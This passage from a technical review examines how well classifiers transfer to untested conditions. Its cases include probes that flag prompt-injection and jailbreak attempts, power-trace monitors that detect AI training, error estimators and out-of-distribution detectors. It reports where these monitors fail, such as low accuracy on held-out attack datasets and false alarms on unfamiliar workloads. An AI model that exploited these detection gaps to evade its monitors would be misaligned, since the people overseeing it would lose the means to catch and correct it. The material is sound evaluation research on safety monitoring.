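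Fomin calculated the 0.912 by pooling the scores of all the held-out prompts, because 11 of the 17 groups contain only malicious or only harmless prompts and so have no AUROC of their own. The pooled scores came from 17 different classifiers. A pooled AUROC can fall because one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, even if each ranks its own prompts well.

Accuracy at a fixed threshold avoids this problem and is closer to what a user would experience. The table compares the probe's accuracy on new prompts from familiar datasets with its accuracy when it had trained on nothing from that dataset. (The two columns use different samples of prompts.)

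| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Half attacks, half harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary company emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |

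Over the 17 groups, accuracy on the held-out dataset averaged 82% and ranged from 43% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. Results also depended on the language model. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, while a probe on the small model Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of them.

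The probes may have learned to recognise datasets, which is enough to get every label right in a dataset that is entirely malicious or entirely harmless. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the probes. It was right 96.6% of the time using a recoded version of another layer's activations. Always naming the largest dataset would be right 14% of the time.

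This proves that the clue was available, but not that the probe relied on it. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets, held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points for random directions. The probe therefore used some of the information that identifies datasets. Because removing that information made transfer worse, it must also have helped to detect attacks. Removing 14 individual features that seemed tied to particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

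Single-class datasets also cannot fully explain the gap in accuracy, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of both classes. Seven attempts to close the gap with standard methods, such as reweighting the training cases, changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

Fomin also grouped the data more coarsely, by category of prompt. Holding out HarmBench alone leaves AdvBench, a similar collection of harmful requests, in the training data. With both held out, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%. Accuracy on a held-out group therefore depends on whether similar data remains in training, and only someone who knows the deployment can judge which figure is relevant.

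The held-out results are probably slightly too good, for two reasons. About a tenth of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in other datasets. For the three models other than Llama, Fomin also used held-out accuracy to choose which layer to read.

### How other text-safety probes transfer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported far worse results earlier, in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes for seven language models on one malicious and one harmless dataset. On random splits, accuracy was above 98%. On unseen malicious datasets, the probes detected only 0% to 43% of the prompts, so accuracy fell by up to 99 points. They still classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in an unseen harmless dataset as harmless.

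With only two datasets in training, a classifier can learn any difference between them. A method that counts short word sequences was nearly as accurate as the probes on random splits. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified most of these harmless sentences as malicious, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. Where Wang and colleagues also reworded the sentences, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

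More varied training data seem to help a lot. Wang and colleagues and Fomin both tested probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B with AdvBench held out. Wang and colleagues' probes, each trained on two datasets, caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench prompts, depending on which malicious dataset was used in training. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 91%. The improvement on HarmBench was smaller, from 8% or 29% to 43%.

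In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) extended the test to 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts and compared five probe designs. The AUROC was 0.998 on random splits. When datasets were held out, it averaged between 0.81 and 0.92 over the seven datasets that contain both classes, depending on the probe design. Overall accuracy fell from above 99% to between 77% and 82%.

The spread in accuracy grew even more than the average error. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points across held-out datasets, while results varied by no more than about one point across random folds. Small variation between random folds shows only that the folds resemble each other. All five designs raised false alarms on at least 97% of one harmless dataset of long conversations involving software tools. No design was best on every dataset. The simplest caught every attack in InjecAgent,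 while the design with the highest overall accuracy caught 7% of them.

Performance fell less in *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026), which held out each of seven safety benchmarks in turn on nine language models and chose settings using only the other six. The AUROC of the best single-layer probe fell from 0.941 to 0.842, and individual held-out results across the methods compared ranged from about 0.73 to nearly 1. These benchmarks all concern whether a single prompt is safe, so the ones used in training may have been more similar to the held-out one than in the larger collections.

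Classifiers that are more accurate in familiar conditions are often more accurate in new ones too, but Sim and Park found an exception. A probe based on the average activations of safe and unsafe prompts scored 0.911 on random splits, below the best single-layer probe, but 0.889 on held-out benchmarks, well above that probe. Someone choosing between the two on random splits would have picked the one that transferred less well. Probes with a boundary fitted closely to the training data separated the classes in that data about 2.6 times as sharply as the simpler averages did, but they lost more than half of that separation on a new benchmark, while the averages lost none of theirs overall.

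A classifier may not transfer at all from one family of tasks to another. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied a simple detector that needs only 100 to 160 pairs of labelled examples. They used 11 collections of text, some about compliance with regulations and others about general safety. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.849 when it had examples from the same collection and 0.728 when that collection was held out, the same average as a model that only counts words. When they held out the whole compliance or safety family, the detector scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.48 in the other, about the same as guessing.

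Thresholds transferred badly even where the classifier still ranked cases well. Using a single threshold for all collections produced false-alarm rates as high as 77% to 94%, so Sadhu and colleagues recommend setting a new threshold for each collection, which requires labelled cases from the new condition.

### Recognising computing workloads from power draw

A classifier can also do well on held-out conditions. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) studied whether an outside inspector could tell what a processor is doing from its power draw, which could help verify agreements that restrict the training of AI models. They recorded 930 five-second power traces on one NVIDIA H200, a graphics processor (GPU) used for AI. Of these, 680 came from 17 AI models, each recorded during training and during inference, the ordinary use of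 a finished model. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers or leaving the processor idle.

Splitting the data by AI model meant that every test was on models missing from the training data. The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy and a macro F1 score of 0.955. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

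The design probably contributed to this success. Every model was run in both training and inference with the same settings, so a classifier could not tell the two apart by recognising the model. In Fomin's collection, by contrast, a classifier could often find the answer by recognising the dataset.

The 97% is evidence about unseen models of a similar kind, from 4 to 21 billion parameters, on that one processor. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that transfer to other devices and hardware designs has yet to be established. The inference traces also leave out an important activity, a chatbot writing its answers, because the models only processed input text.

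The result is less informative about new non-AI workloads. These have no model to group by, and if recordings of the same workload were on both sides of a split, the test did not measure how the classifier handles an unfamiliar workload. Even if each workload was held out completely, the 25 chosen are a small part of what a data centre might run.

A classifier that looks perfect can fail on unfamiliar workloads. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power draw of whole workloads and built three rules to distinguish training from inference. All three had an AUROC of 1.00, even when trace length or meter noise changed. Kimpson and colleagues then set each threshold so that 1% of inference traces would raise a false alarm, and tested the rules on ordinary workloads that involve no training: a repetitive non-AI computation, a power controller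 that cycles on and off, and inference with requests arriving at regular intervals. All three rules labelled nearly all of these traces as training.

The simulated workloads show that a 1% false-alarm rate on one kind of harmless workload need not hold for another. They were built to have a regular cycle like that of training, so they do not show how often such false alarms would occur in a real facility. Good results on ordinary workloads also do not show that the classifier would detect training that an operator deliberately disguises.

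### From held-out results to a claim about deployment

In the running example, the held-out tests gave a mean error rate of 4.8% and a worst rate of 30%. If the untested conditions resemble the average held-out condition, the estimated error rate for the whole deployment is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4.8%, or about 1.4%. If they resemble the worst one, the estimate is 3.9%. Which estimate to use depends on what the developers know about the untested conditions.

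The developers can also use these results to assume a limit on the classifier's error rate in untested conditions. The bound of 11.5% allowed for the classifier being wrong about every case from an untested condition. If the developers assume that its error rate there is at most 30%, the bound falls to 0.9 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.5%. The held-out tests make this assumption more plausible than a guess, but the next condition could be worse than all ten. If the developers had happened to choose only the nine easier conditions, they would have seen no error rate above 2%.

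A bound without such an assumption requires conditions drawn at random from the population of interest, with the number of conditions as the sample size, as in the earlier calculation for hospitals. It also requires testing a single classifier, because the ten classifiers in a leave-one-out test share most of their training data. Their successes and failures are therefore not independent, and the binomial formula does not strictly apply. Developers who want the bound could draw 30 hospitals at random, train a classifier on 20 of them and test it on the other ten.

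Leave-one-out testing never tests the deployed classifier, which the developers normally train on all ten conditions after the tests are over. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) notes that cross-validation in general estimates the average loss of models trained on the reduced data. The deployed classifier is trained on one more condition than any classifier tested, so its error in a new condition will probably be a little lower than the estimate. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* points out that adding folds cannot remove this slight pessimism, because more folds would require data from new sources.

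Adding a condition to the training data does not always help, though. In Fomin's study, accuracy on one dataset of email attacks rose by 9.9 points when two related datasets were also left out of training. Developers who need evidence about the exact classifier they will use can set several conditions aside permanently, test on them once and deploy the classifier without retraining it. This leaves them less training data, and they need new conditions to test on if they change the classifier afterward.

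## Estimating error from unlabelled deployment data

Held-out tests measure a classifier's performance in conditions from which the developers already have data. Once the classifier is in use, it also receives inputs from untested conditions, but without correct labels. Several methods estimate the error rate from these inputs, and one bounds it. All of them depend on an assumption about how the new conditions differ from the tested ones because, as Garg and colleagues proved, the data alone cannot identify the error rate in the new conditions. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that, in its model of evaluation, no amount of unlabelled data reduces the number of labelled cases needed below a minimum, which grows with the variety of labelling rules that might be true.

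### Confidence scores

Most classifiers give each class a probability and choose the most probable class, whose probability is called the classifier's confidence. Neural networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar inputs, so estimating the error rate as one minus the average confidence usually gives too low a figure. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed alongside their proof, uses confidence only to sort cases.

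In the running example, the classifier got 10 of the 1,000 validation cases wrong, or 1%. The developers sort the cases by confidence and place a threshold just above the ten lowest scores. If the tenth lowest is 0.62 and the eleventh is 0.64, the threshold could be 0.63. They then collect 1,000 unlabelled inputs from untested conditions and count how many score below 0.63. If 70 do, the estimated error rate in untested conditions is 7%, and the estimate for the whole deployment is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 7%, or 1.6%.

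The ten least confident cases need not be the ten errors. Perhaps only six of them are, in which case four errors lie above the threshold and four correct answers lie below it. The method works on the validation set because these two groups are the same size. For the target, with $s$ as the score and $t$ as the threshold,

$$\mathrm{err}_T=\Pr_T(s<t)+\Pr_T(\text{wrong},\,s\ge t)-\Pr_T(\text{right},\,s<t)$$

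The ATC estimate is the first term alone, which equals the true error rate only if the other two terms still cancel. Suppose the classifier gets 60 of the 70 low-scoring inputs wrong, along with 240 high-scoring inputs. The true error rate is then 30%, but the estimate is still 7%.

Garg and colleagues also tried scoring with negative entropy, which uses all the class probabilities instead of only the highest. Across their image and text datasets, ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

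Difference of confidences (DoC) is a simpler method that adds the fall in average confidence to the validation error rate. If the validation error rate is 1% and average confidence falls from 98% in validation to 94% on the new inputs, the estimated error rate is 5%. Overconfidence doesn't bias this estimate if it is the same in both conditions. If the classifier becomes more overconfident in the new conditions, DoC underestimates the error rate.

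### Agreement between classifiers

We can also measure how often two classifiers agree, which requires no labels. The simplest method uses this agreement rate as an estimate of their accuracy, but it fails when the classifiers make the same mistakes. For example, two networks that both rely on a hospital's stamp may agree on nearly every X-ray from a new hospital while making the same errors.

A better method makes use of a regularity that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, documented with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on the target against its accuracy on the source. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line:

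$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S)+b$$

The probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, turning 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Training a model for longer, on more source data or with different settings moved it along the line but not off it.

The fit was often close. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are later attempts to recreate its test set. On both, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation between over 1,000 models. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98%. But the tumour patches from five hospitals showed no such line. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate at the new one.

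Finding the line this way takes labelled target cases. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered a way around this for neural networks. Wherever accuracy followed a line, the agreement between pairs of networks did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. Their simpler method, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Take a group of networks and measure how often each pair agrees on source inputs and on target inputs.
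2. Apply the probit to these shares.
3. Fit a straight line through the points, one for each pair.
4. Put a network's source accuracy into the equation of this line to get its estimated target accuracy.

With the reported coefficients, the agreement line predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 will have 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, while the true accuracy line gives 87.9%. The difference is larger on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line predicts 87.6% and the true accuracy line gives 83.6%.

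A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the target data, and needs at least three networks. Developers who have trained only one can use copies saved during its training. With these copies, its estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on a recreated test set for ImageNet.

Baek and colleagues compared the methods by the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points:

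| Target | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Recreated ImageNet test set | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images from later years | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Tumour patches from a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

Every method did poorly on at least one of the last two targets, but someone using ALine would have had a warning from the poor fit of the agreement line. The line accounted for only 23% of the variation on the tumour patches and 42% on the wildlife photographs, compared with more than 99% on the other three targets. Developers can check this fit without labels, and neither ATC nor DoC has a similar check.

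Still, a good fit is evidence but not proof, because it would look the same whatever the correct target labels were. The match between the two lines is also specific to neural networks. For other classifiers, such as random forests, accuracy can follow a different line from agreement.

### When the relation reverses

A classifier that does better on the source can do worse on the target. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how wrong training labels can cause this. No relevant feature of an image explains a wrong label, so a network that fits every training label has to memorise the wrong ones using irrelevant details, called nuisance features. On source data, each has only a small effect on the network's answer. If these features change in the target, the small effects can add up.

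They prove this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier gives noticeable weight to $k$ nuisance features, and the shift tends to push each one against the classifier's answer. The total push grows in proportion to $k$, while the random variation around it grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, so with enough nuisance features the classifier will almost certainly get the shifted input wrong, unless the original input was far from the boundary between the classes.

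More training data can raise a classifier's accuracy on the source while lowering it on the target. This happened in a simulation with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. The larger training sets contained more wrong labels, and the classifier used more nuisance features to memorise them.

Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had introduced an artificial link between region and label. With clean labels, source and target accuracy rose together. When they added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they fit every label, the networks with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. Networks that did not fit every label, for example because training ended early, still showed a positive but weaker relation between source and target accuracy.

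So much noise is unusual, and the experiment shows only that a reversal can happen, without measuring how often it does. Developers who suspect that many of their training labels are wrong still have a good reason to avoid fitting them all. The result is also a reason not to choose between classifiers on source accuracy alone. The satellite experiment compared accuracies, so it does not show whether agreement between these networks would have revealed the problem.

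### A larger test of the estimators

Most of these methods are known for their results on a few popular image collections. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on 29 target datasets with 1,444 trained models. Some of the ten produce a score rather than an estimated accuracy, so the benchmark uses rank correlation to measure how well each method ranks the models on a given dataset. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0 means it is unrelated to the true ranking, and −1 means it is exactly reversed. A method can therefore have a rank correlation of 1 even if all its accuracy estimates are 20 percentage points too high.

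The table averages the published correlations over the datasets with each type of shift. (It leaves out two types with only one dataset each.)

| Type of shift | Datasets | All ten methods | ATC | DoC | Agreement on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption, such as blur or noise | 4 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Image style, such as sketches | 5 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Method of data collection | 8 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
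| Background | 2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Time or region | 2 | 0.38 | 0.43 | −0.26 | 0.76 |
| Camera location | 3 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Demographics | 3 | −0.03 | 0.42 | −0.16 | 0.15 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods work on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. This is true on average, but datasets of the same type differ a lot. Nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on corrupted CIFAR images, but only four did on the most severe corruptions of ImageNet. Nine also passed 0.7 on a collection of natural photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. None did on either of the two collections of wildlife photographs from new camera sites. (The averages for all ten methods are somewhat pessimistic, because they include an energy-based score that ranked models backwards on 23 of the 29 datasets.)

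On the tumour patches, agreement on the line had a correlation of −0.64. Someone using it to choose a network for the new hospital would probably have picked one of the worse ones.

The worst results came from three datasets in which the target was a single group that the models handle badly. One target consisted of blond men. Most blond people in the training data were women, so the models tended to classify these men as "not blond" with high confidence, and confidence-based methods then count the errors as correct answers. Spurious cues, such as gender in this example, seem to matter more than how narrow the group is. Yu and colleagues predicted accuracy separately for each category of a different image collection, which had no strong spurious cue, and the average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

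Two methods had correlations between −0.79 and −0.96 on these three datasets, probably because both compare the predicted labels on the target with the proportions of true labels in validation. If everyone in the target is blond, a perfect classifier predicts "blond" every time. Its predictions are far from the validation proportions, so both methods rate it as poor.

### A bound from a deliberately hostile critic

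An error estimate that is close on average can still be too optimistic in the case that matters. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, try to bound the error using the same unlabelled inputs. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs.

For a classifier $c$ and a critic $h$, the disagreement discrepancy is

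$$\Delta(c,h)=\Pr_T(c\ne h)-\Pr_S(c\ne h)$$

If $h$ gave every input its correct label, disagreeing with it would be the same as making an error, and $\Delta$ would be exactly the increase in error from source to target. Nobody has such an $h$ for the target. The method therefore searches for the critic with the largest discrepancy and assumes that the correct labels would give a discrepancy no larger than that. Under this assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

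$$\mathrm{err}_T(c)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(c)+\widehat\Delta(c,h)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target cases used to calculate the first two terms. These cases must be separate from the ones that trained the critic.

The last term covers sampling error. With 5,000 source cases, 5,000 target inputs and 95% confidence, it is $\sqrt{25{,}000\times3.0/50{,}000{,}000}$, or 3.9 percentage points. With 1,000 of each it is 8.7 points, and increasing the target inputs to a million would reduce it only to 7.7. Source cases matter more because each one affects both the source error and the disagreement on the source.

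Suppose the critic in the running example disagrees with the classifier on 2% of the validation cases and 15% of 1,000 inputs from untested conditions. The bound on the error in untested conditions is 1% + 13% + 8.7%, or 22.7%. The bound for the whole deployment is 0.9 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 22.7%, or 3.8%, compared with 11.5% without any assumption. It holds with 90% confidence because it combines two 95% bounds. The developers can get this improvement only if they can tell which inputs come from untested conditions. If they apply the formula to 1,000 inputs from the whole deployment, the disagreement rate is lower but the sampling term stays the same, and the bound is about 11%.

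A critic that could follow any rule might agree with the classifier on every source input and disagree with it on every target input, which would make the bound useless. The critics therefore have to be restricted, but if their rules are too simple, they might miss disagreements between the classifier and the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which take as input either the network's internal features or its logits, the raw scores it gives each class. The resulting bound is usually much tighter than a divergence bound because it has to hold for only one classifier rather than a whole family.

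The bound is only "almost" provable because it depends on the assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this assumption is plausible because the critic's labels are chosen to make the classifier fail, whereas the correct labels are not. This argument is reasonable for hospital scans but, like the appeal to simple rules, weaker for spam. Apart from sampling error, assuming that the true labels give no larger discrepancy than the critic is also the same as assuming that the bound holds, so the case for the method rests largely on its track record.

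Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks with 99% confidence. For ordinarily trained networks, the error stayed within the bound on 98.9% of the shifts when the critic used logits, and on all of them when it used features. But the bound was loose, on average 15 percentage points away from the true error with logits and 28 with features. ATC's estimates were only 6.7 points away on average, but they were too low on 70% of the shifts, by an average of 8.4 points. An estimate with no optimistic bias should be too low only about half the time.

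Other methods can be made safer by adding a margin. Rosenfeld and Garg chose a margin for ATC on all but one of the datasets, aiming to cover 95% of shifts, and tested it on the remaining dataset. ATC with the margin covered 94.4% of shifts, and its average distance from the true accuracy was 15 points, the same as for the disagreement bound. Much of the bound's advantage in coverage therefore comes from estimating accuracy conservatively. But where ATC with the margin still failed, it overestimated accuracy by almost 9 points, compared with 0.1 points for the disagreement bound.

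Developers can predict one failure of the bound, which can occur when a network is trained with domain-adversarial methods. These methods adjust the network's features until source and target inputs look alike. A critic that disagrees with the network only on the target could be used to tell the two apart, so the training also suppresses the critic's disagreement, whatever the true error is. For such networks, the bound based on logits held on only 75% of the shifts.

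Someone who has target labels can sometimes prove that the assumption held. Rosenfeld and Garg proved it for 56% of the larger shifts using features and 26% using logits, and they never disproved it. But developers who have the labels needed for this check could also measure the error directly.

Mishra and Liu (2025) tighten the bound in *ODD*. When some target inputs closely resemble source inputs, the critic is trained to both agree and disagree with the classifier on similar inputs, and it often disagrees more than necessary. Mishra and Liu train a second classifier to estimate how likely each input is to come from the target, and give less weight to disagreement on inputs that look like source inputs. This adds the assumption that the original classifier's error on these shared inputs is no higher in the target than in the source.

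In their comparison, using logits reduced the bound's average distance from the true accuracy to 11.9 points, from 15.3. It also lowered coverage from 98.9% to 93.4%, so the tighter version failed 6.6% of the time instead of the intended 1%. Most of these failures were small, averaging 2.9 points, but the original version is still the better choice for someone who needs a bound.

Mishra and Liu also point out that both versions assume a single labelling rule for source and target. If the rule changes, the bound needs an extra term, the joint error $\lambda$, as the divergence bound does.

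### The suitability filter

Developers often need to know only whether the classifier is about as accurate on the new data as it was in validation. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) use a statistical test to decide this.

The filter requires a second set of labelled source cases, which the developers use to fit a logistic regression that estimates the probability that the classifier's answer is correct. The regression's inputs are 12 signals calculated from the classifier's output on each case, such as its confidence and the gap between its top two scores. The developers then average this correctness score over the validation set and over the unlabelled inputs.

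A non-inferiority test compares the two averages. It starts from the hypothesis that the new average is lower than the old one by more than a chosen margin $m$, and declares the classifier suitable only if the data reject that hypothesis. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". The test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\bar p_T-\bar p_S+m}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S+s_T^2/n_T}}$$

where $\bar p$ is an average score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. For large samples, $z$ must exceed about 1.64 to keep the chance of a false approval below 5%.

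Suppose the average correctness score is 99% on the 1,000 validation cases and 98.2% on 1,000 deployed inputs, with standard deviations of 8 and 10 points, and the margin is 2 points. Then $z$ is about 3.0 and the filter approves the classifier. With only 100 deployed inputs, $z$ is about 1.2 and the result is inconclusive. Having less data therefore makes the filter less likely to approve the classifier, whereas it would make an ordinary test for a difference more likely to miss a problem.

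In their main experiment, Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 tests, with a margin of zero, on a classifier that recognises land use in satellite images. The filter never approved the classifier in the about 8,400 tests where accuracy on the new images was more than 3 points lower than in validation. The filter made a few false approvals when the drop was smaller. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher than in validation, it approved the classifier at least 80% of the time.

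These tests are far from independent, because they recombine 46 sets of images and three trained networks. The satellite images are also a favourable case. In ODP-Bench, ATC had a rank correlation of 0.96 on them, and 0.98 and 0.81 on the other two datasets that Pouget and colleagues used. The results therefore give little evidence of how the filter would perform on shifts where confidence is misleading, such as the one between hospitals.

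The 5% limit on false approvals applies to the average scores. It extends to accuracy only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that their average equals the true accuracy, on both the source and the target. If they are off by known amounts, the developers can correct the margin:

$$m'=m+\delta_S-\delta_T$$

where $\delta$ is the average score minus the true accuracy. Suppose the scores are accurate in validation but 10 points too high in deployment. The true accuracy of the classifier approved above is then 88.2%. The corrected margin is −8 points, so the new average would have to be more than 8 points higher than the old one, which is impossible when the old one is 99%. With the correction, the filter would never approve this classifier.

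However, calculating $\delta_T$ requires target labels. Pouget and colleagues recommend that developers periodically collect a small labelled sample from users, but they did not correct the margin in their own experiments. Developers can do without target labels if the target is a subgroup of the source that they can identify in advance, because they can then calibrate the scores for that subgroup on source data. An untested condition is rarely such a subgroup. The filter also tests only average accuracy, so a classifier that has become much worse on a rare class could still pass.

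### Comparing the methods

All five methods need labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs. They differ in what else they need and in what they offer:

| Method | Also needs | Result | Fails without warning when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Confidence scores | An estimate | The classifier is confidently wrong more often than in validation |
| DoC | Confidence scores | An estimate | Overconfidence grows in the new condition |
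| Agreement on the line | At least three neural networks, or saved copies of one | An estimate, with a check that needs no labels | Agreement follows a line but accuracy does not follow the same one |
| Disagreement discrepancy | Features or logits, and a trained critic | A bound with stated confidence, if the true labels are no worse than the critic's | The true labels differ from the classifier's in a way that no linear critic finds |
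| Suitability filter | A second labelled source set and a chosen margin | A limit on false approvals, if the scores are calibrated on the target | The correctness scores are too high on the target |

Two papers from 2026 address weaknesses that several of these methods share. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class, because overconfidence tends to be worse when classes are unbalanced. Their tool, MOVAL, also estimates measures other than accuracy, which matters for tasks such as breast screening, where positive cases are rare.

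*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing estimators for relying only on the classifier under test, whose outputs become less trustworthy as the shift grows. Its method also uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Because the foundation model was trained differently, its outputs may reveal mistakes that the classifier makes with confidence, but the estimate then depends on how well the foundation model performs in the new condition.

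## How out-of-distribution detectors work and what they miss

The methods that use unlabelled data estimate or bound the error rate for a whole batch of inputs, whereas an OOD detector scores inputs one at a time. It flags those that look unfamiliar, so that the system can withhold its answer or send the case to a person. In the running example, 10 of the 11.5 percentage points in the overall bound come from untested conditions. A detector that flagged every case from those conditions, and no others, would leave only cases that the 1.7% bound covers. Real detectors fall short of this, slightly in some tests and by a lot in others.

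### Five scores

Each of the detectors below calculates a score $s(x)$ that should be high for familiar inputs, and flags $x$ if the score is below a threshold $\lambda$.

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which papers on detection call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). If $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, then

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_c\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The energy score uses the same logits but also depends on their overall level:

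$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a classifier of planes, cats and trucks gives an image the logits 1, 4 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.7, 54.6 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94, and the energy score is the logarithm of 58.3, or 4.07. A second image has the logits −2, 1 and −3, each 3 lower than the first image's. Its MSP is still 0.94, but its energy score is only 1.07. A detector based on energy could therefore flag the second image and pass the first, while one based on MSP can't distinguish them.

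Other scores use the network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the logits. Let $f(x)$ be the features of $x$, $\mu_c$ the average features of the training cases in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of features within classes. The Mahalanobis score is

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 4 units from the nearest average along the first feature scores −(4/2)² = −4. An image 2 units away along the second scores −(2/0.5)² = −16. The second image's lower score means it is more unusual, even though it is closer to the average in a straight line.

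The nearest-neighbour score is minus the distance from $f(x)$ to the features of the $k$-th closest training case:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x)=-\lVert f(x)-f(x_{(k)})\rVert$$

Unlike the Mahalanobis score, it doesn't assume that each class forms a single cloud around its average.

The fifth score, $\ln p(x)$, comes from a generative model, which learns how likely each input is under the training distribution. It requires neither labels nor a classifier.

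### Thresholds and miss rates

Developers usually have no examples of the inputs they want to catch, so they set the threshold on familiar data. With the 1,000 validation cases of the running example, they could place it just above the 50 lowest scores, so that 95% of familiar cases pass. Benchmarks then measure the share of OOD inputs that also pass, called FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate). "Positive" here means accepted as familiar, so FPR@95 is the detector's miss rate at that threshold. The 95% refers to the familiar cases it accepts, not the OOD inputs it catches.

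In the running example, 9,000 of every 10,000 deployed cases come from tested conditions, and this threshold would flag about 450 of them. If the miss rate were 65%, the detector would also flag 350 of the 1,000 cases from untested conditions and miss the other 650. More than half of its flags would then be false alarms.

AUROC measures how well a detector's score ranks familiar inputs above OOD ones, but a detector can have a good AUROC and still miss many OOD inputs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 detectors on one strong image classifier and several collections of OOD images. On one collection, the best AUROC was 84.2% and the lowest miss rate was 65.0%. On another, the best AUROC was slightly worse, at 83.3%, but the lowest miss rate was much better, at 48.2%.

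For the 655 images in the first collection, the standard error of the miss rate is about 2 percentage points. However, a detector's miss rate in an untested condition is as unknown as the classifier's error rate, because neither has been measured there.

### New classes and changed appearance

Those 655 images came from ImageNet's validation set. In an earlier project, researchers had rechecked all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these again and kept the ones that clearly show something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that the original annotators had labelled "electric ray".

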